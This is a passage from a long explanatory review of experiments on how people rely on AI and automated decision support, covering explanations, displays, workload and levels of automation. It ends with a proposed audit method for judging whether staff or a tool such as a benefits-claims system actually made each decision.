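Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They gave ten logic questions to 80 students in four groups of 20, and again the AI was right on six:

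| What students saw | Right overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students whether the AI was right or wrong, and those who saw them did better than the AI alone. But in the fact-checking study, giving people both reasoning and verdicts did harm when the AI was wrong.

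A likely explanation is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. If the AI claims that one statement follows from another, the student can check by reading both. A rater who reads that "multiple sources confirm" a claim has to open the sources to find out. With the visual puzzles, the student has to match a description in words to a pattern of shapes, which is also difficult. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better when they take the same form as the problem.

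They also warn that their experiments can't isolate the cause, because the visual and verbal tasks used different models and different kinds of explanation. Each group was small, and even with the best display, students failed to find the right answer to more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

Evidence can also be hard to check. Le and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which 95 people explained their decisions about the same 12 houses. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. The evidence consisted of weights that the model had calculated, so people could check it only against their own ideas about houses. It had the same effect as a verdict, although the display didn't include one.

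Quotations and documents are easier to check because the reader can judge them independently of the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people on Prolific to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's stated certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest got neither. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

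Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. But explanations partly replaced the documents. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

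The gap between 73% and 36% suggests that people can recognise many wrong verdicts when they have the evidence in front of them. It doesn't show how much the documents contributed, because every group had them, or whether people would have done better without the verdict. The researchers' pilot offers a hint about the second question. When participants had no time limit and only had to decide whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task to make participants pay attention to the AI.

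Participants also had trouble judging the quality of the documents, because the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A system that selects documents with many statistics could therefore look more trustworthy than it is.

### Seeing the answer before the evidence

Access to evidence may help less once a person has seen the machine's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer from GPT-4 that argued for one of two options, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was actually right on 75% of the questions.

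After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people took any support for a claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. The same thing happened in the second of two waves, when participants could earn 15 dollars for each correct answer.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not help, as they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

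A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only the answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 58% and 50%. With only ten people this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that seeing the answers moved everyone's score towards GPT-4's own 75%, which would raise the scores of weak researchers and lower those of strong ones.

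People may be less swayed by an AI's answer when they see arguments for both sides. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older OpenAI model whose initial answer was right on three of them. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, this group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than the model, which was right 75% of the time.

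The result is hard to interpret because the model's replies didn't always match its initial answer. People ended up right in 72 conversations where the initial answer was wrong, but in 20 of those the model's replies had supported the right answer.

The debate in the fact-checking study had a similar effect on over-reliance, but raters learned nothing useful from it. Jain and colleagues note that the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display and that they hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. Raters may have skipped it.

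These results support letting people look at the evidence before they see an answer, as a precaution. None of the experiments tested this directly by showing the same people the evidence and the verdict in both orders. A late verdict, like a late warning, may also be easy to dismiss, as it was for the confident students with the puzzles.

### Paid participants and known answers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid online participant, a freelancer or a student. They had little or no experience of the task, and their mistakes harmed no one. A radiologist knows more, has more to lose and may have used the same tool for years. Her greater skill could make her less dependent on a verdict, as it seems to have done for the practised raters. But she also has less time per case than someone given 20 minutes to research one question.

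The participants also encountered errors far more often than most users would. The AI was wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions in every experiment except those that covered all 1,918 sentences. People who know that a tool is often wrong have good reason to check it. If it were wrong only once in 200 cases, they might stop opening the evidence, and then a display that worked well in the experiment would make no difference.

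Finally, researchers can score a display only if they know the right answers. These were easy to get for house prices and puzzles, while the fact-checking study relied on the votes of trained fact-checkers. People who check advanced AI systems may not have right answers to compare against. Jain and colleagues expect expert answers to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and point out that there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as moral ones.

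## Whether organising information lowers mental effort, and at what cost

Reading and judging quotations takes more work than reading a verdict, and a busy doctor may not do it. Advocates of evidence-only support answer that software can save her effort by finding the facts and keeping them in view, leaving her more attention for judging them. Whether this works depends on which effort the software removes.

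### Finding facts and weighing them

A doctor who suspects a clot needs the patient's history, heart rate, blood results and earlier scans, which may be on four different screens, so she has to remember what was on one while she reads the next. Suppose she spends six minutes finding these facts and holding them in mind, and three minutes working out what they mean. A tool that puts everything on one screen might cut the six minutes to one and still leave her three minutes of interpretation. A tool that prints "low risk" might cut the whole task to twenty seconds. The label saves more effort, but the doctor no longer works out for herself what the facts mean, which is the judgement the hospital wanted from her.

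A good design reduces the effort of finding and remembering facts but leaves the user to weigh them. These two kinds of work are not always easy to separate. A doctor searching old notes for a scan may come across a mention of a swollen calf, which she would miss if a tool took her straight to the scan. Grouping facts also takes judgement, because if the software files the swollen calf under "muscles and joints", far from the patient's chest symptoms, she may never connect them.

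### How a layout saves effort

When someone has to compare facts, the simplest way to save mental effort is to put them side by side. *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) describes this kind of help as converting memory retrieval into visual search. For example, a doctor doesn't have to recall yesterday's heart rate if she can see it.

Facts are also easier to interpret in context. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the example of a marathon runner whose low resting heart rate keeps setting off a hospital alarm. If the screen shows the runner's usual rate beside the current one, a nurse can see that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient.

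The format of a display should match the question the reader wants to answer. A table suits a doctor who wants to know the patient's oxygen level at three o'clock, while a graph suits one who wants to know whether it has been falling. Researchers call this match cognitive fit. Without it, the reader has to convert the information in her head before she can reason about it. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend numbers and icons for simple situations with little uncertainty, and graphs for complex, uncertain ones. They drew 14 such rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners had used them to assess products. Assessing products this way doesn't show whether following the rules leads to better decisions.

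Finally, a screen can show a short summary and give the detail only to people who ask for it. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested summaries on request in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time, and decided when to stop looking. They could write notes and ask a language-model assistant to summarise those notes. One version of the assistant gave the gist and another kept the details.

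People made more accurate choices with the assistant than without it, especially when useful facts turned up unpredictably. People given the gist combined the evidence more efficiently, while those given the details explored more. A doctor who tends to order too many tests may therefore need the gist, and one who tends to stop too early may need the details. The assistant worked only from people's own notes, so it saved them the effort of remembering but couldn't supply a fact they had overlooked.

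### The US Navy's research on decisions under stress

In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to improve training and decision support. Its researchers argued that existing systems often added to a commander's burden because they were complex and their designers had ignored basic facts about how people take in information.

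Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) had teams work through simulated air-defence scenarios, varying the workload and how ambiguous the situation was. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, they report that even experienced officers were poorly served by their existing systems in tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore.

The prototype that followed had six modules that combined raw data into forms suited to the commander's main tasks. Morrison and colleagues based the displays on two ways people reason under pressure. In recognition-primed reasoning, a commander sees that a situation resembles one he has met before and knows what to do, so a display can help by making the familiar pattern easy to spot. In explanation-based reasoning, he looks for an account that fits all the evidence, such as that an approaching aircraft is an airliner on its normal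 route, so a display can help by keeping that evidence together. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe the goal as minimising mismatches between how the decision-maker thinks and how the system presents information.

The early tests are good evidence that the old systems served officers badly, but they can't show how much of the problem a better layout would solve. For the programme's last phase, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned research on combining decision support with training (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). Some caution about military systems in general is also sensible, because people often claim, without proper scientific testing, that such systems make decisions quicker and better. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) point this out in *Decisions, Decisions ... and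 Even More Decisions*, their study of a field trial of a land-warfare system.

### Keeping track of a negotiation

Recent experiments on civilian tasks measured both effort and performance. In Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's study, 32 people each played a tenant negotiating a lease with a landlord played by OpenAI's GPT-4. The two sides had to agree on one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent covered. Each issue had seven options, and each side could see only how many points each option was worth to it.

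If the rent covered everything, for example, the tenant got 110 points and the landlord 20. With a slightly less generous package, the tenant got 100 and the landlord 35. The tenant could therefore give up 10 points so that the landlord gained 15, and ask for something in return on another issue. Finding such exchanges across seven issues means remembering many earlier offers.

The researchers built a display that kept track of information people would otherwise have had to remember. It had a row for each issue and a column for each option, with green shading on options that the landlord seemed likely to accept and that were good enough for the tenant. A bar underneath showed how far the range of likely agreements had narrowed.

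The software used Bayes' rule to update the shading. It began by treating all seven options as equally likely to suit the landlord. If the landlord then proposed option 4, the software multiplied the probability of option 4 by 0.8, of options 3 and 5 by 0.4, and of the rest by 0.1. Rescaling these so that they add up to 100% gives 40% for option 4, 20% for each of its neighbours and 5% for each of the other four. If the landlord next proposed option 5, the same calculation would put options 4 and 5 at about 43% each. (This assumes a consistent landlord and leaves out a factor that marks down options outside the range of its past offers.)

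The researchers chose the multipliers from pilot tests and rules of thumb, so the 43% can't be treated as a calibrated probability. As well as organising facts, the display comes close to recommending options, because the brightest green marks those that are both likely to succeed and good for the tenant. Tenants could still propose whatever they liked.

Without the display, tenants' scores held steady up to three issues, then fell by about one standard deviation between three and five issues and again between five and seven. With it, their scores did not fall significantly. The display brought agreements 12.4 points closer to the best available trade-offs with seven issues, 5.5 points closer with three and only 0.09 points closer with one. Tenants using it also reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

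A good layout should achieve this, but practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone negotiated without the display first and with it afterwards. The researchers chose this order so that the display wouldn't influence how people negotiated without it. There was no improvement when people negotiated only one issue, which is slight evidence against practice as an explanation, though a single issue also leaves less to learn. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the display made sessions shorter or longer, and it reports identical statistics for time pressure and confidence, which is almost certainly a mistake.

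### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of accessing the same factory data. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a dashboard of charts and filters or a chatbot that looked up the data and answered questions. Each manager did three tasks, starting with the easiest, which was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

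| Task | Average score, chatbot | Average score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard | Workload advantage of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 1.74 |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 0.91 |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 0.78 |

(The last column comes from a statistical model of the managers' NASA-TLX ratings, in which zero would mean no difference.)

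On the easy task, the chatbot saved managers effort and time. They also scored higher with it, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference was significant. On the hard task, managers with the chatbot still felt they were working less hard, but they did no better and finished no sooner. Figliè and colleagues' figures show that the workload advantage shrank as the tasks got harder but did not disappear (the 95% confidence interval for the hard task runs from 0.29 to 1.26), although they write at one point that it did.

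They suggest that managers can easily get facts from the chatbot but have trouble keeping them in view. A manager who has asked six questions must scroll back or remember the answers, while a dashboard shows many figures at once so she can compare them. This fits the negotiation result, in which a display that stayed on the screen helped most when there was most to remember. But the hard task always came last, so managers had also had time to get used to the dashboard, which could explain some of the narrowing.

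The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check it with another analytical tool, which supports the researchers' advice to combine the two. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot to find every mention of leg pain in ten years of notes, then read the entries side by side on a screen.

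### Numbers, traffic lights and the right amount of detail

Designers sometimes replace numbers with colours to make uncertainty easier to take in. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested this with 104 people, about half of them students. Participants answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and showed how well each one matched, either as a decimal number or as a traffic light.

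The colours did not save effort. The average workload was 31.9 out of 100 with traffic lights and 27.3 with numbers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The format did matter for the two emails on which the AI ranked the right reply second:

| AI's scores for its top two replies | Lights for the same replies | Right with numbers | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
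| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

In the first row, the right reply had a red light, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. In the second, the numbers still made one reply look better than the other, but both replies had yellow lights, so people using the lights had to read both and choose. Markus and colleagues suggest that this choice could be why the workload was slightly higher with lights. If so, the extra effort went into weighing the replies, which a good design should still leave people to do.

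Two emails are not enough to settle which format is better, and the emails may have differed in difficulty. People also did better with numbers on one email where the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain why. But the result shows how a colour cut-off can help in one case and mislead in another.

More detail about uncertainty may not help. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnoses with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a lot. They conclude that a moderate amount best supports appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

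The evidence that some detail is better than none looks stronger than the evidence that moderate detail is better than a lot. According to the paper's abstract, moderate detail and a lot of detail both improved cognitive load and people's understanding of the system, both of which helped explain better reliance. A lot of detail did not make the system seem more transparent, but perceived transparency did not explain reliance. A designer can apply these findings by starting with a short statement of uncertainty and putting the rest behind a click.

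### First answers and the cost of checking

Organising information well doesn't ensure that people think about it. One remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make a doctor enter her own diagnosis before she sees the machine's. She then has to consider the case, and can compare her answer with the machine's. Markus and colleagues describe an early test of this approach, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but took more mental effort, and people did not enjoy it.

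In another early result, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people check an AI's answer more when checking takes less effort, which suggests a way to increase checking without forcing it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a check catches 80% of its errors, and every missed error adds an hour to the doctor's work later. On average, each check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of later work, so she saves time overall if a check takes one minute but not if it takes five.

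The patient would want the five-minute check too, because a missed clot would be far worse for him than losing an hour. A hospital can bring the two interests closer by making the check easier, for example by linking each claim in a summary to the relevant line of the original note.

Later studies suggest that both remedies have limits. In a study by Reicherts and colleagues, investors who wrote out a plan first took longer, but their portfolios were not clearly better. In a puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, confident students usually kept their first answers when the AI disagreed, even though most students' first answers were wrong. Requiring people to answer first can therefore lead them to rely too much on their own judgment instead of on the AI.

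People don't always check information, even when checking is easy. In Warren and colleagues' study, everyone could open the documents equally easily, but people who also got an explanation were less likely to open all of them. The explanation may have made checking seem less necessary.

Quan and Chin's assistant used a milder form of forcing. After each summary, it asked people to state their priorities or what they still needed to know. This takes a few seconds and directs attention to what is missing. But everyone who got a summary also got the question, so the experiments can't show how much the question contributed.

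A hospital could also save effort by requiring a first answer only in some cases. If each answer takes a minute, a doctor who sees 60 patients a day would spend an hour on them. The hospital might require one only when the tool's estimate is close to the decision threshold, where a small error could change the decision. That would miss patients whose estimates are wrong but far from the threshold. As with late warnings, the doctor could also infer part of the tool's answer from the request. Asking for a first answer in a random selection of cases as well would make that inference less reliable and catch some of the errors far from the threshold.

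### What a low effort score can hide

A lower workload score is good if the software saved the user a search, but the score would also fall if the user stopped thinking about the case. None of the six NASA-TLX ratings separates the effort of finding facts from that of weighing them. On the hard factory task, the managers with the chatbot may have felt less burdened because it did the searching, or because they questioned its answers less. Their task scores and times were similar to the other group's, so the results fit either explanation.

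In the negotiation study, tenants reported less effort and reached better agreements. They may have used the freed attention to look for good exchanges, or they may have just picked the brightest green cells. The better agreements make the first explanation more likely but don't prove it. Researchers could test this by shading the wrong cells in a few negotiations. Tenants who were still thinking would notice that the shading didn't match the landlord's offers, while those who were following the colours would get worse deals.

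A hospital can run a similar test with old cases whose outcomes it knows. It could leave the swollen calf out of some summaries, keep the original note one click away, and count how many doctors find it. If doctors report less effort with the new screen and find the calf as often as before, the screen has probably reduced only the work of searching. If they find it less often, they have also skipped some work that the patient's care required.

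## How to tell whether the person or the system decided

A doctor who notices a swollen calf that the software's summary left out is still examining the case for herself. But one such find doesn't show who makes the decisions in her department, and neither does her signature on the forms. The legal tests mostly depend on whether she had the authority, time and information to decide, and a hospital can provide all three without anyone using them. The answers to four other questions are better evidence: which part of the work the software takes over, how often it changes people's answers, whether people can tell its good advice from its bad, and who chose the settings that turn an estimate into an outcome.

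### Which part of the work the software takes over

A system that orders a pilot to climb takes over more of the decision than one that only shows nearby aircraft. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) predicts that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more harm it does when it fails.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and others published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The researchers ranked the versions by how much they automated and by how people did with them, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order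 minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance changed. The result for awareness was only just statistically significant in a test for an effect in one direction.

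The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. But they found this pattern while looking for explanations after the main analysis, and at least two of the six experiments didn't measure performance after a failure, so the −0.90 comes from at most four.

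One of the 18 experiments, described by Wickens, shows such a failure. Participants steered a simulated robot arm by hand, with a line on the screen showing the path, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. After six runs with correct guidance, the researchers entered the wrong coordinates on the seventh, so the line led the arm into a table. People using the autopilot did best on the ordinary runs but worst on the seventh. The line alone had also helped on the ordinary runs, and its users' performance suffered little when it was wrong.

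### Doubts from nuclear plants and cockpits

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the trade-off. In one, routine performance even got worse with more automation. They also report that several airlines tried to define levels of automation for their pilots and gave up, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't form an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, none of the engineers said yes when a speaker asked whether they found the concept useful.

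The four experiments are weak evidence in either direction, however. Only one of them measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran a more realistic test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews were more aware of the situation when more was automated, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

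In their reply, Wickens and colleagues point out that a valve in the plant had failed, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Working software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, which a trained operator may know without knowing whether a particular valve is open. Each order of conditions also had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch when more was automated.

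The reply makes a good case that the simulator study didn't test what happens when the aid is wrong. It doesn't show that the trade-off exists in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is an open question.

A newer experiment supports part of the prediction, though its participants were again students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to move one. For the other half, the software moved an aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a difference of just under half a standard deviation, but they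 did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The experiment didn't measure awareness, so it can't show why these students were slower.

The stage a tool automates suggests where an auditor should look. If software orders the scan unless the doctor objects, the auditor should find out what the doctor does when the order is wrong. But a tool that only analyses may still determine the decision in most cases, for example by labelling patients "low risk", and doctors may routinely overrule a tool that recommends. Language models also make the stages harder to separate, because a single reply can summarise the notes, name a diagnosis and propose a drug.

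### How often the tool changes the answer

Suppose two offices decide claims for housing benefit using the same tool, which advises "pay" or "refuse". In both, the staff end up agreeing with the tool in 95 of 100 cases. Their managers then ask staff to write down an answer before they see the tool's advice. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the tool | 93 | 70 |
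| Changed to match the tool | 2 | 25 |
| Kept a different answer | 5 | 5 |
| Agreed with the tool in the end | 95 | 95 |

In every 100 decisions, northern staff at first disagreed with the tool in 7 and gave way in 2 of those (29%). Southern staff disagreed in 30 and gave way in 25 (83%). Switching the tool off would therefore change 2 decisions in 100 in the northern office and 25 in the southern office. An inspector couldn't detect this difference from the rate of final agreement with the tool, which is 95% in both offices.

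The 25 changes don't prove that the southern staff were deferring to the tool. A case worker might first refuse a claim because she can't find proof of income, then pay it because the tool found a payslip on page 40. The tool led her to change her answer, but she judged the payslip herself. Another might change her answer because the screen showed "pay" and she assumed the tool was right.

The office can separate the effect of the advice from that of the documents by hiding the advice in a random part of the cases and showing only the documents the tool found. If staff still change about 20 answers in 100, the documents account for most of the 25 changes made when staff see both, and the advice adds perhaps five. If they change only four, most of the 25 came from the advice. Someone would also have to compare the documents with the full file, because a one-sided selection could sway even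 a careful reader.

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks as a test. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may stick to that answer, and that in many real jobs nobody records an answer before the tool gives its own. The first answer also has to come before any contact with the tool, because if the tool has already sorted the file, it may have influenced both answers.

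Alternatively, the office could give the same claims to two people, one with the tool and one without. Suppose they disagree on 30 claims out of 100. The tool may not account for all of these disagreements, because two people without it might disagree on 22. The office therefore also needs some pairs in which neither person uses the tool, and only disagreement above the rate in those pairs is evidence of the tool's influence. This method avoids the problem of first answers, but it takes more staff time and can't show which individual decisions the tool changed.

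Asking staff how much they rely on the tool is easier but much less informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who felt that they relied on the AI followed it more often, but the feeling accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Trust is no better a guide. An earlier study by Griffiths's team linked rising trust to slower reactions when the automation failed, but in the 2025 experiment, students whose trust rose later caught more of the missed conflicts.

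### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

A count of changed answers doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person who follows it on seven. If she follows the seven right answers and overrules the three wrong ones, she gets all ten right. If the seven she follows include all three wrong answers, she overrules three right ones and gets only four right.

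Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two rates, which again require a first answer:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people yield to right advice. Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, it is the share in which she changed to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people resist wrong advice. Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, it is the share in which she kept her answer.

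Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgement. An older approach includes these cases and counts following any wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten used the older one. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

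In the southern office, staff and tool disagreed at first on 30 claims. Suppose later checks show that the tool was right on 24 of them and the staff on six. Two quite different groups of staff could have made the same 25 changes:

| | Careful staff | Indiscriminate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded when the tool was right | 22 of 24 (92%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Resisted when the tool was wrong | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
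| Changed their answer | 25 | 25 |
| Right in the end | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The indiscriminate staff gave way 83% of the time whether the tool was right or wrong. They did worse than the tool, which was right on 24, while the careful staff did slightly better than it. The indiscriminate staff's two rates, 83% for giving way when the tool was right and 17% for holding firm when it was wrong, add up to 100%. The total is always 100% for people who give way equally often to right and wrong advice, including those who always give way (100% and 0%) and those who never do (0% and 100%). Only a total above 100% is evidence that people can tell right advice from wrong.

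Schemmer and colleagues' own results look less impressive by this measure. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
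| Total | 101.5% | 108.4% |

The researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who saw only the advice changed their answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they seem to have resisted advice whether or not it was right. The highlighted words helped a little, making people more likely to accept right advice (*p* = 0.05) without making them significantly less likely to resist wrong advice.

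Reporting both rates matters because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people yielded to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the paper found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

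### Planting errors

An office that wants to measure how well staff resist wrong advice needs cases in which the tool is wrong, and with a good tool these are rare. If the tool is wrong on 5 of 100 claims and staff would have been right on 3 of those, an auditor gets 3 useful cases, and often nobody will know which ones they are until much later.

Schemmer and colleagues had the same problem. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight. An office can similarly take closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach wrong advice to some and right advice to others, and mix them into the ordinary work, removing them before any payment or refusal goes out. The tool's real mistakes are best, because invented ones may be unusually easy to spot. The office can calculate the two rates from the results, but not its everyday accuracy, since staff would normally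 see far fewer errors.

Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of how often staff resist them. If staff resist 8 out of 10, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If they resist 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

Wickens argues that people respond worst to the first failure because they don't expect it. The first planted error each person sees is therefore the best guide to how she normally works. After noticing a few, she may check more carefully. The extra checking spoils the measurement but helps the claimants, so an office might keep planting errors after the audit has ended.

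A person can miss a planted error without being careless. In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used a tool that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. The first time it gave advice that would have sent one aircraft towards another, people with an extra display showing altitudes coped much better than those without it. If southern staff accept a wrong "refuse", the auditor should check whether they could have seen from the screen that it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues add that some errors have no pattern that a person could detect. If all the errors are like that, the best policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever is right more often.

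The two rates also leave out errors that people and the tool share. The northern staff gave the same answer as the tool on 93 claims before they saw its advice. If eight of those answers were wrong, neither rate would show it. No one can calculate the rates for decisions without a correct answer, such as how much weight to give a claimant's unusual circumstances.

Published rates are also a poor guide to what an office's experienced staff will do, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

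### Who set the threshold, the options and the default

Staff can pass all of these tests and still have little control over what happens to claimants. Suppose the tool advises "refuse" whenever the estimated probability that a claimant is ineligible is above 30%, but the office thinks that refusing an eligible claimant is four times as bad as paying an ineligible one. By the same reasoning as with the CT scan, the office should refuse only above 80%, so the tool's advice contradicts the office's values on every claim between 30% and 80%.

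The options a system offers can also affect how much of the decision is the person's. If the screen offers only "pay" and "refuse", a case worker who wants to ask for another payslip can't do so. She may choose carefully and independently between the two, but the screen's designer has already ruled out the answer she would have given.

Defaults affect the cases that nobody looks at. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a month and the software refuses any claim that nobody has opened within ten days. If staff have time for 600, the software refuses the other 400 without anyone considering them. A report that staff overruled the tool in 5% of the cases they reviewed would leave out those 400. Setting the default to "hold for review" would probably change more outcomes than training staff would.

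An auditor should ask who chose each setting, when and why, and who can change it now. Someone other than the case worker may have set the threshold, and there is a good reason to have one threshold for everybody, because otherwise a claim's outcome would depend on who opened it. If the head of the office set it after weighing the harms, a person made that part of the decision and can answer for it. If the supplier set it to get the highest score on its test data and the office never asked about it, nobody responsible for the claimants has weighed the harms.

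But knowing who set the threshold doesn't show what staff do with the advice. They may ignore a badly chosen threshold, or follow a well-chosen one without reading the claim.

### An audit using all four tests

An office could combine the tests like this:

1. **Follow a few cases from start to finish.** For each stage, write down what the software does, what the person does, and what happens if the software is wrong or nobody responds. Include the cases that no one opens.
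2. **Trace the settings.** Find out who chose the threshold, the options, the order of the evidence and the default. Work out the ratio of harms that the threshold implies, and ask the person accountable for the decisions whether she agrees with it.
3. **Measure influence.** In a random sample of ordinary cases, record an answer before staff see anything from the tool, then the tool's advice, then the final answer. In part of the sample, show the evidence without the advice.
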